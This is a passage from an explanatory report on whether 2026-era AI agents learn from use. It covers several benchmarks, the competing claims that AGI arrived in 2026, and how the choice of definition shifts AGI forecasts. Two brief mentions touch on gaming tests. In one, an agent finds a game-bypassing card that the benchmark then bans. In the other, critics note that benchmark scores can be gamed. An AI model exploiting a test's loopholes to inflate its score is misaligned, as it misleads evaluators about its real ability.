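| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | 6.6% | 7.7% |
| Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | 13.2% | 18.2% |
| Notepad, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2% | 9.4% | 0.3% | 8.1% |
| Whole conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6% | 6.2% | −7.6% | 3.6% |

All twelve systems learned something on average, but the best closed only about a quarter of the gap between its stateless score and the maximum. Nearly half of that system's average gain came from the furniture forecasts. Without them, it would have closed an average of 16% of the gap.

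Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning, which keeps the whole conversation, outperforms dedicated memory systems. This is clearest for Sonnet 4.6, whose gain was 25.4% with the whole conversation and 18.2% with a notepad. ACE did badly and was the most expensive system, at about $63 per run. The evidence on Mem0 is more mixed. With GPT-5.4, its gain was about the same as with the whole conversation in the paper and higher on the leaderboard, but its reward was lower in both. The notepad also beat the whole conversation with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A safer conclusion is that memory software didn't reliably improve on keeping the whole conversation. Keeping it all is possible here because the series are short, but it wouldn't be for an assistant that worked for years.

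A system can also show a high gain because its stateless run was very poor. On the survival estimates, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of the twelve systems but still the lowest reward, so an employer would need both figures.

The newest model on the leaderboard is Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026. The leaderboard has no human scores, although Snorkel AI is working on human baselines for some of the series.

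### How experience misleads an agent

Experience sometimes made the systems worse. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the betting unit in poker) when it played each hand afresh, but only 115 when it kept a notepad.

A common mistake was overreacting to the latest result. In the furniture series, an agent decided that it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. After the next score, it gave that one round of feedback more weight than everything it had seen of New York demand, decided that it had underestimated the same product, and forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years.

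Agents also failed to use what they had recorded. By the fifteenth survival task, one agent had seen three earlier studies that measured family history and other traits missing from the current data. It had notes on those studies, but decided that the patient groups defined by those traits "don't apply here", gave all 28 groups the same estimates, and scored almost nothing.

These failures reflect a tension between retaining old knowledge and adapting to new conditions. Asawa and colleagues divide each gain into retention, measured on the first task after conditions change, when only old knowledge can help, and adaptation, measured on the tasks that follow. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain from retention, while systems that kept the whole conversation tended to adapt well. Both ACE and GPT-5.4 with its whole conversation showed almost no retention. But retention is measured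 on very few tasks. In poker, the opponent changes only four times in 120 hands, so only four hands measure it.

Another benchmark, AgentCL by Shu and colleagues, tests agents' memory on controlled sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks, including whether they can combine what they learned from different tasks. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites AgentCL to support the point that retained experience does not necessarily help.

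### What EdgeBench means by learning speed

*EdgeBench* (July 2026), a paper from the Seed research group at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, claims that the speed at which AI agents learn doubles about every three months.

The benchmark has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, mathematics and games. They take human experts 57 hours on average, and an agent can work on each for at least 12 hours. The agent tests its work locally and submits versions to a separate judge, which returns scores or other feedback. In one task, an agent running GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 12 hours, though only 27 of its 224 submissions improved that score noticeably.

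Progress on a single task is irregular. Averaged over all 134, it closely follows a smooth curve:

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid / *t*)^β)

Here *S*(*t*) is the best score so far after *t* hours, *S*max is the score the curve approaches, *t*mid is the time needed to reach half of *S*max, and β sets how steeply the score rises. If *S*max is 60, *t*mid is two hours and β is 1, the score is 30 after two hours, 40 after four and about 51 after twelve. Eventually, each doubling of time adds less than the one before.

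Learning speed, a simpler measure, is the number of points a model gains in two hours, averaged over 18 of the tasks. ByteDance chose tasks on which the models' first attempts were about equally poor, averaging about 7 out of 100. Learning speed rose roughly eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026), which alone would mean a doubling every 74 days. The three-month figure comes from a line fitted to the two leading models at each release date.

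Learning speed measures progress within one task, because every trial starts afresh. An agent could have a high learning speed and retain nothing the next day. ByteDance did not test whether spending 12 hours on one task makes an agent better at another.

Some of the progress may reflect prior knowledge, which Chollet's formula tries to discount. Choosing tasks on which the models' first attempts are similar reduces this problem, but a model that already knows more about fixing bugs can still improve an equally bad first draft faster.

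A separate experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 gives better evidence. On 17 tasks, the model either worked continuously for 12 hours or made six separate two-hour attempts and kept the best result. It scored 43.0 in the continuous runs and 36.1 with restarts, so it used what it discovered during a task and did not benefit only from having more attempts. But ByteDance reports this comparison for only one model, so it is unclear how much of the eightfold rise comes from better use of experience.

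### Hints, feedback and second tries

Help during a test can look like learning too. In AHABENCH's mysteries, the model first sees part of an example dialogue about the story it has to solve. This hint shrinks from the full dialogue on the first story to nothing on the seventh, while the solved stories accumulate. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 86 on the first story, 61 with a two-turn hint and 37 with no hint. With hints, it scored an average of 50 points more than in unaided attempts at the same stories. Without a hint, it scored only 12.6 points more than when unaided, and that gain came from experience.

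Cheng and colleagues call the difference a "withdrawal gap", and it ranges from 36 to 52 points across the five models. With a gap like this, an evaluator could easily mistake help for learning. The gap isn't evidence that the models forgot anything, since Qwen scored its 86 before it had solved any stories. The fair measure of learning is the gain on the seventh story.

The same benchmark also tests what models learn from different kinds of teaching. After attempting a computational problem, a model sees either the correct answer alone or the answer with an explanation and working code. It then gets a new problem that requires the same method. Qwen solved 94% of the new problems after seeing the explanation and code, but only 6% after seeing the answer alone. Corrections at work are often more like the answer alone, such as when a client gives a bookkeeper the right total without saying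 how to reach it.

The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests professional work more directly. Experts wrote 120 tasks from 89 jobs. Each task has five assignments that build on one another, and the agent has to pass each assignment to unlock the next. In one task, an engineer's assistant lists the bug fixes available for a computer chip, then uses the list to diagnose a fault, repair the design, check its security and write a notice to customers. The agent's weights stay frozen, but it can keep notes and skills across all 120 tasks.

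The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 42.2% of the assignments with one try at each. In another run, agents received feedback and a second try at assignments they failed, and Opus 5 completed 47.7%. The median improvement across 17 combinations of model and harness was 5.3 percentage points.

This improvement combines the effects of feedback and an extra attempt, so it is not a stateful-minus-stateless gain. The CLE Team acknowledges that measuring retained knowledge would require a separate comparison with agents that start each task afresh.

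The low completion rates for later assignments also leave it unclear whether agents improve with use. When allowed a second try, the median agent passed the first assignment in 62.5% of tasks and all five in 8.3%. An agent with a constant 62.5% chance of passing each assignment would complete all five 9.5% of the time. The results therefore show no obvious improvement from one assignment to the next, but later assignments also have more requirements, which could hide any improvement.

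### Practice at a board game

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether agents improve with practice at one game. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, chose an obscure board game because models were unlikely to have memorised good strategies for it. The part of the game that Epoch uses takes an experienced player two to four hours. An agent plays this part ten times. Each attempt is scored out of 21 objectives, and only the better of the last two scores counts. The software running the agent regularly compresses the conversation, so the agent has to write down any specific details it will need later.

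To isolate learning, Epoch compares the published score with the agent's better score when it plays only twice and has to do well immediately. Both figures are the better of two attempts, so extra chances to get lucky don't explain the difference.

In July 2026, agents in Epoch's experiment gained nothing measurable from practice, and some did worse. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives after ten games than after two in one version of the experiment, while other leading models achieved two or three more. This is some of the best evidence that learning from use has improved, because the experiment tested recent models and included a baseline without practice. However, all the trials used the same game, and Epoch stopped running 18-game trials because the extra practice made little difference.

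Scores also rose partly because GPT-6 Astra found a card that let it bypass much of the planning about travel and fatigue. Epoch's best human player had found the same trick. Epoch then banned the card because it wanted to test more than whether an agent could find "one weird trick". But finding such a trick through play and reusing it is a clear case of learning, even if it makes the game a worse test of everything else.

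Epoch also paid people to play, and the best of them achieved all 21 objectives. With the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models' final scores began to exceed the median person's on average. Epoch measured learning differently in people, by comparing their first two games with their last two, so human and AI gains are not directly comparable.

### Faster research with similar results

Qin and colleagues tested whether experience helps agents with machine-learning research. Their agents had 30 minutes to build a model for each problem, such as forecasting electricity use, and the problems came in related series of three to five. One copy of the agent kept its conversation and files throughout a series, while another started afresh on each problem. Qin and colleagues replaced the names so that agents would not recognise familiar datasets.

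They measured both the quality of the final model and how early the agent found good ones. The speed score averages the agent's best result so far over the half hour, counting it as zero until the agent produces a valid model. An agent whose first valid model came after three minutes, scored 80 points and was never improved on would have a speed score of 72, or 40 if that model took 15 minutes.

| Agent's model | Gain in speed score | Gain in final result |
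|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 21.3 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.9 | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 0.2 |

Agents with experience led those without it by an average of 24 points after a quarter of the time, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline. Most of the advantage came from producing a better first working model, or producing it sooner, rather than from improving it more effectively afterwards. The smaller speed gains may be partly due to chance, since Sol's gain varied by up to 7 points when Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment, and they ran the other comparisons only once.

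The final results suggest that most of these agents became familiar with the work without becoming better researchers. An employer would still value this kind of learning, just as they would value a new bookkeeper who, after a month, produces the same accounts in half the time.

### Notes, transcripts and weights

Current systems learn from use, but how much varies greatly by task. The models of early 2026 improved a lot at forecasting furniture sales but hardly at all at poker. Newer models improve with practice at a board game at which their predecessors failed a few months earlier. None of these experiments covers more than 120 related tasks in a row, so they don't show whether an agent would keep improving for a year. Without comparable figures for human improvement, it is also hard to say whether closing a quarter of the gap is poor or respectable.

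All of this learning happened with frozen weights, so a system can benefit from earlier tasks without changing its weights. Asawa and colleagues, the CLE Team, and Qin and colleagues did not test systems that change their weights, so their results can't show whether doing so would work better.

The evidence comparing notes with fuller records is better. Sonnet 4.6 learned more from its whole conversation than from a notepad. In *EdgeBench*, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000, even though it could save files in both cases. Notes evidently leave out things that agents need later, as GPT-6 Astra's notes did in ARC-AGI-3.

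Relevant notes don't always help, either. Qin and colleagues gave some agents cards summarising lessons from earlier problems in the same series, and others cards from an unrelated series. With relevant cards, three of the four AI models tested built better first models but then searched more slowly. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, unrelated cards improved the final results about as much as relevant ones, so the specific lessons may have had little to do with the improvement.

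Many of the failures come from choosing the wrong lesson, which could happen wherever a system stores it. An agent that overreacts to one month's furniture sales would make the same mistake if it trained the lesson into its weights, and the lesson would be harder for a person to find and delete. An outside audit of Epoch AI's test found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. Epoch AI declined to make agents tidy their notes, because it considers that ability part of the test.

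How an agent stores what it learns would matter more over years of work, when the whole conversation no longer fits in the input. Updating the model's weights might then work better for skills like those of Patel's editors, but these tests involve few such skills. Agents improve on them mostly by learning facts and rules that fit in a sentence, such as which prices are in cents.

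## The claims of 2026 that AGI has arrived

Although AI agents had an uneven record of learning from use, investors, academics and chief executives announced in 2026 that AGI had arrived. Most of them either used a criterion that doesn't require lasting learning or gave no criterion.

### Agents that figure things out

In January, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital announced that AGI was "here, now". Its *2026: This is AGI* defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out", which Sequoia admits is too imprecise to settle any philosophical debates. Figuring things out takes knowledge, which a model gets from its initial training, and reasoning, which Sequoia dates to OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. It also takes the ability to keep trying until something works, which Sequoia thought coding agents such as Claude Code had acquired in the previous few weeks.

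Its main example is a founder who asks an agent to find someone to promote a product to software engineers. The agent finds hundreds of people with the right job title, but a title doesn't show who is good at the job, so the agent looks for popular conference speakers instead. It checks which of them have a real following on Twitter and which seem to be losing interest in their current job. Of the last three candidates, it rules out one who has just changed jobs and one who runs a newly funded company, then drafts an email to the third, finishing in 31 minutes.

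The agent needs a good deal of autonomy to do this, but it doesn't need to learn from use. It could forget the founder's preferences that evening and still meet Sequoia's definition.

Almost any working agent would also meet the definition, because every working agent figures out something and Sequoia doesn't specify how hard the tasks must be, how many kinds there must be or how often the agent must succeed. It says that agents, like generally intelligent people, can work on their own for hours, but later estimates that they probably work *reliably* for about 30 minutes. Its other test is whether you can "hire" an agent, which is similar to the test proposed by Ben Mann, who reviewed a draft. Most of its examples are specialized products for separate occupations, such as Harvey for law and Juicebox for recruiting, rather than one general system.

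The blog post *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* makes a more sweeping objection. A line fitted to data gives answers for values nobody has tried, so in a sense it figures out something new, yet nobody thinks the line is intelligent. The post argues that an agent is only a more complicated model following a script. The example shows how loose Sequoia's wording is, but the argument would apply equally to any computer program, whatever it could do.

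### Human-level intelligence without autonomy

Four academics at the University of California San Diego made the most careful case in February. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary invited by Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can.

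In an article for the university, Erika Johnson explains how they apply it. They look for abilities in many fields and for strong performance within each. They don't require perfection or a humanlike mind, and they sort the evidence into three levels:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
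- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues argue that leading models already meet the first two, and that almost no human meets the third. Johnson mentions a 2025 experiment in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual humans.

Readers of the philosophy site Daily Nous quoted and disputed key passages under its post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. On autonomy, Chen and colleagues concede that models don't form their own goals, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user starts a task. But they compare current models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked. They argue that such an oracle would be intelligent, so "intelligence does not require autonomy".

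The oracle is a good example of intelligence without initiative. But planning and recovering from mistakes are cognitive tasks too, so a system that can do "almost all" cognitive tasks seems to need the capacity for autonomy. One reader, Will Conner, found it plausible that general intelligence also requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, and complained that the commentary hardly argues against this.

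The commentary answers the objection that children learn concepts from a few examples while language models need vast amounts of data. It replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a single year. They do play equally well, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner would be more intelligent, so the example won't persuade anyone who shares that definition.

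It also concerns only how the masters reached their level. Either of them could study a new opening today and play it next month, whereas a model with frozen weights would need a saved note to do the same. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues also think the industry sets inflated standards for AGI, such as "instant learning". This complaint is fair, but a critic can still ask for lasting learning at an ordinary human pace.

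### Replies to the commentary

Tech Policy Press traces the commentary's argument to functionalism, the view that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued against this view on Daily Nous. In principle, a large enough lookup table could respond sensibly to anything someone typed, but nobody would call the table intelligent. When a person gives good answers, we also know that a human brain produced them, and Maudlin thinks it is reasonable, not biased, to take this into account.

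*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a similar reply published in *Nature*, argues that Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes when only people are. Nobody fully understands how the mind works, but engineers built language models and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci thinks this principle is enough to explain what the models do, and that to establish AGI, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism can't fully explain its behaviour.

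No ordinary computer could meet this standard, because its mechanism always accounts for its behaviour. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists completely explained the brain. Knowing that a model predicts tokens doesn't explain how it solves a particular problem. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the commentary, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems but "do not understand why we were successful".

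Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus also replied in Nature. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that such claims confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility. This is a better objection because evidence can support or refute it. GPT-5.5's scores of 85% on GDPval and 6% on the Remote Labor Index support it, since doing well on one set of professional tasks did not mean the model would do well on the other.

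The preprint *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* extends the objection to correct solutions of open problems in mathematics. The charge of gaming is much weaker here, because a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody knew. But such solutions are evidence of a model's ability in mathematics, not in most other work.

### An AI that runs a company

In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman suggested to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, that an AI would qualify as AGI if it could run a successful technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI" (Geo News, 2026). He had in mind an agent that might create a viral web series, a digital influencer or a short-lived app with millions of users, but he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

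Fridman's criterion is demanding if it means running a company for years, since that requires planning, recovering from mistakes and learning what customers want. Huang instead accepted one brief success, which would be weak evidence of ability if many agents were trying. If each of 100,000 agents had a 1-in-100,000 chance of succeeding, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

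OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

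Brockman came closer to giving a criterion in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, given before the launch. The interviewer suggested that AGI has something to do with continuous learning. Brockman replied that the real question is whether a system can "learn from you" and adapt to your needs. He called it a detail whether the memory is in the weights or in a scratchpad the model writes to. He expected Astra, its predecessor or its successor to cross "most people's AGI threshold".

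This is quite different from the Charter, which doesn't mention learning. It also differs from what Brockman said in an earlier podcast. *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, a summary of that podcast, quotes him predicting AGI within a couple of years, in the form of an AI that could do almost any intellectual task on a computer.

Brockman didn't tell Stratechery how much a system has to learn or how long the learning must last, so "can learn from you" covers anything from remembering a name to mastering a job. In the same interview, he said that some of the instructions OpenAI had carefully written to teach its models how the company works now make Astra perform worse. He saw this as a sign of progress because Astra finds better methods on its own. The same effect is also a problem for any system that learns through notes, because advice that helped one model may make its successor worse.

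On 6 September, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Free Press Journal reports that he cited four years of rapid progress at OpenAI and the Nvidia hardware that trained Astra. Neither is a criterion for AGI. Hours later, Marcus objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. TechSpot (2026) wrote that Huang sounded in both March and September as though he was trying to sell more chips. A commercial motive is a good reason to look for independent evidence, though it doesn't make him wrong.

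### Tests that Astra had not taken

On 10 September, the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years. It found "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI" and noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a test in the statements it examined.

Astra's published results vary widely. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which tests multi-step professional work. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a whole workflow. Business Standard reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

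Other tests had not been run on Astra. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a system to create something that its designers can't explain from its design, and Vannacci's standard is similar. More generally, the AGI Society notes that Astra has not been directly evaluated on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

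It also reviews proposed tests for robots. In the coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. Astra would need a robot body to attempt this, so a failure would count against it only if AGI has to include physical skills.

The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI announced its proposed Navier–Stokes proof within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, but a more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

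Other researchers were unconvinced that the published results amounted to AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh said in Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of AGI, and that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

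### Ten tasks and a threshold of eight

In his reply to Huang, Marcus referred to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had drawn up for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027:

- Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters without making anything up.
- Do the same for a new novel.
- Write engaging short biographies without inventing facts.
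- Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- Turn mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that software can check.
- Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.
- Write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar.
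- Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

A system has to do the last three tasks with little or no human involvement. Marcus and Brundage treat success at eight or more of the ten as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. They do not treat it as a requirement, so a system that does only seven could still be AGI.

The list is broad but includes little about learning. Only the video game item requires a system to learn a new skill, and the system doesn't have to retain it. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that Astra could do something similar in simple grid games, but those are a much narrower range than "almost any" video game.

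Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The threshold of eight tasks strengthens this objection, because a system can complete at most seven without succeeding at one of the three prize-level tasks. Very few people could succeed at one, and requiring it sets a much higher standard than the "well-educated adult" in the psychometric definition, which Marcus also helped to write.

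### Verdicts on Astra

The table shows whether GPT-6 Astra meets each of the main definitions of AGI. The verdicts are judgements based on published results, and someone who interprets a definition differently could reach a different verdict.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wang: adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources | Undefined | It has no pass mark. Astra adapts within a task, but its weights don't change |
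| OpenAI's Charter: most economically valuable work | Fails | In October, OpenAI's agents still finished only 35% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided |
| DeepMind's levels: Competent AGI | Not measured | There is no fixed set of tasks, and there seems to be no published rating |
| Ngo's t-AGI | Not measured | METR's tasks cover mainly software, not most cognitive tasks |
| Legg and Hutter: universal intelligence | Undefined | It is a scale without a threshold, and nobody can calculate it exactly |
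| ARC Prize: any human skill, learned as efficiently | Not measured | Astra did very well, but only on 55 games, and ARC Prize does not claim it is AGI |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Not measured | There is no agreed sample of new tasks |
| Psychometric definition: 100% in ten abilities | Not measured | There seems to be no published score. Memory between sessions would probably cost it points |
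| Patel: complete automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs | Fails | It still can't complete many single tasks reliably, let alone whole jobs |
| Hassabis: every human cognitive ability | Fails | It can't retain a skill from use unless someone or something saves it |
| Sequoia: figuring things out | Passes | It worked out the rules of unfamiliar games |
| Chen and colleagues: almost all human cognitive tasks | Passes, by their standard of evidence | They thought weaker models already qualified |
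| Fridman: running a billion-dollar company | Not measured | Huang described a possibility, not a company that an AI had run |
| Brockman: a system that can learn from you | Undefined | He gave no amount or duration of learning |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | Not measured | There seems to be no published trial of all ten |

The evidence for Astra falls well short of the Charter's standard, even for work on a computer. This is the most debatable of the verdicts because the Charter's wording is so loose. A defender of the AGI claim could also point out that people would fail many of the tasks in these benchmarks.

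Astra passes only two of these definitions, and according to Sequoia and to Chen and colleagues, the models of early 2026 already met them. Its release brought a large improvement in capability, but none of the definitions in the table supports dating AGI's arrival to September.

### The models of November

The next releases don't seem to have brought a comparable claim. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as a model "for your hardest projects" and emphasises better work at a lower cost. It scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost. If GPT-6 Astra's September score of 59.3% still applies, the new score is about 64.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 5.5 points lower than GPT-6.2 Astra, about the same as GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored nine points higher than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench-Science,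 a test of scientific work.

These results don't change any verdict in the table. They slightly strengthen the case for AGI under the Charter, but a five-point gain on one test of professional work is far from showing that a model outperforms people at most work. They also don't measure whether either model gets better at a job by doing it.

InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement. Despite its name, this rating concerns the model's ability to speed up the development of new AI. A model could be very good at that without being able to learn from its own work, such as by remembering what a client told it the day before.

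## How the choice of criterion changes the forecast date

A forecast of AGI needs a criterion, just as a claim that AGI has already arrived does. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes nine predictions for the next 12 months, the last being "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions every year. He counted two of last year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that the AGI prediction gives no definition of AGI to grade it by.

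Forecasting sites avoid this problem by publishing resolution criteria, the conditions under which they will declare that an event has happened. In effect, these criteria define AGI, and the forecast is an estimate of when that definition will be met.

### Metaculus's two questions

The forecasting site Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. The easier one is now about "weakly general AI". An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, required a single system to do four things:

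- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots.
- Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
- Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms, using less than 100 hours of play.

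The harder question asks about the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, reproduces its criteria:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to unmask the machine.
- Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from instructions, given a suitable robot body.
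- Average at least 90% on a set of questions from many academic and professional fields, with at least 75% in each.
- Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer.

A 26 July 2026 copy of Metaculus's list of questions gives median dates of August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one.

Only the easier question tests learning. Its 100-hour limit restricts experience, and its limit on SAT exams restricts prior knowledge. Chollet's formula divides by both quantities. But neither condition requires the model to learn after release, so a developer could train it on the game for 99 hours, freeze its weights and submit it.

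The harder question tests some autonomy, because the robot must build the car by itself, but it doesn't test learning. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the market's creator worried that "a rigid model" unable to create new capabilities for itself might qualify. The criteria also test reliability only weakly, since a single demonstration is enough for both the Turing test and the car.

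### A panel, a survey and an automated coder

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) forecast when AI would meet a much more demanding standard. The system must be on sale. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much as human labour to run.

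The panel's median dates for AGI are 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, but these assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Both groups' median estimate of that happening was 80%. The experts' answers therefore imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% × 50%). Their overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, halfway between their 50% for 2050 and their 75% for 2065. That puts their unconditional median in the late 2050s, though combining medians this way is only approximate.

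The question also asks when most panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, which could be later than when it first exists. A footnote describes the standard differently, as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Panelists who used that standard would reasonably give later dates.

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, gives the results of its latest survey, run in December 2024. The survey uses two criteria. High-level machine intelligence means AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that, for any occupation, machines *could be built* to do the work better and more cheaply. The median date was 2042 for the first and 2098 for the second, according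 to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

This gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that could do every task could do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers don't know why the gap is so large, but think the definitions and question wording may contribute.

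The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. AI Impacts' definition doesn't require deployment, although respondents may have thought it did. Alternatively, the word "occupation" may bring to mind things that "task" doesn't, such as dealing with colleagues and learning on the job.

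The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecasts something narrower, an "automated coder", which Lee describes as an AI that can do an AI company's coding in place of its human programmers. In the group's April 2026 update, Kokotajlo forecast it for 2028. An automated coder needs a lot of autonomy but little breadth, so it could arrive well before AGI.

The same group also uses a broader standard, "top-human-expert-dominating AI". Sarma and colleagues explain that such a system must match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including adapting to new situations and learning new skills. Because this standard includes learning, the forecast date for the automated coder shouldn't be used as the date for top-human-expert-dominating AI.

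### How much of the gap is definition

| Criterion | Forecaster | Median date | Requires learning from use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | 2028 | No |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | August 2028 | No, but it must learn one game |
| 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | Superforecasters | 2028 | No |
| The same | Experts | 2030 | No |
| The same | General public | 2037 | No |
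| First general AI system | Metaculus | October 2032 | No |
| Better than top professionals in every office occupation | Superforecasters | 2047, if before 2100 | Not explicitly |
| The same | Experts | 2050, if before 2100 | Not explicitly |
| High-level machine intelligence | AI Impacts respondents | 2042 | Not explicitly |
| Full automation of labour | AI Impacts respondents | 2098 | Not explicitly |

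These dates are up to 70 years apart. Metaculus and AI Impacts surveyed different forecasters, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference comes from definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel about two criteria. When the criterion changed from eight-hour software tasks to AGI, the median date moved by 20 years for experts and 19 for superforecasters. On the software question, the medians of the three groups differ by up to nine years. In this survey, the choice of criterion mattered about twice as much as the choice of group.

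The 20-year difference comes partly from the wording of the definitions and partly from how much harder the experts believe whole occupations are than software tasks. Someone who expected programming skill to carry over quickly to law and accounting would give two dates much closer together.

AI Impacts' 56-year gap is weaker evidence, because AI Impacts asked only some participants about high-level machine intelligence. The dates also depend on how researchers process the answers. Each respondent gives three years, each paired with a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that researchers then have to fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same milestone in different ways can also shift the estimate by 10 to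 15 years.

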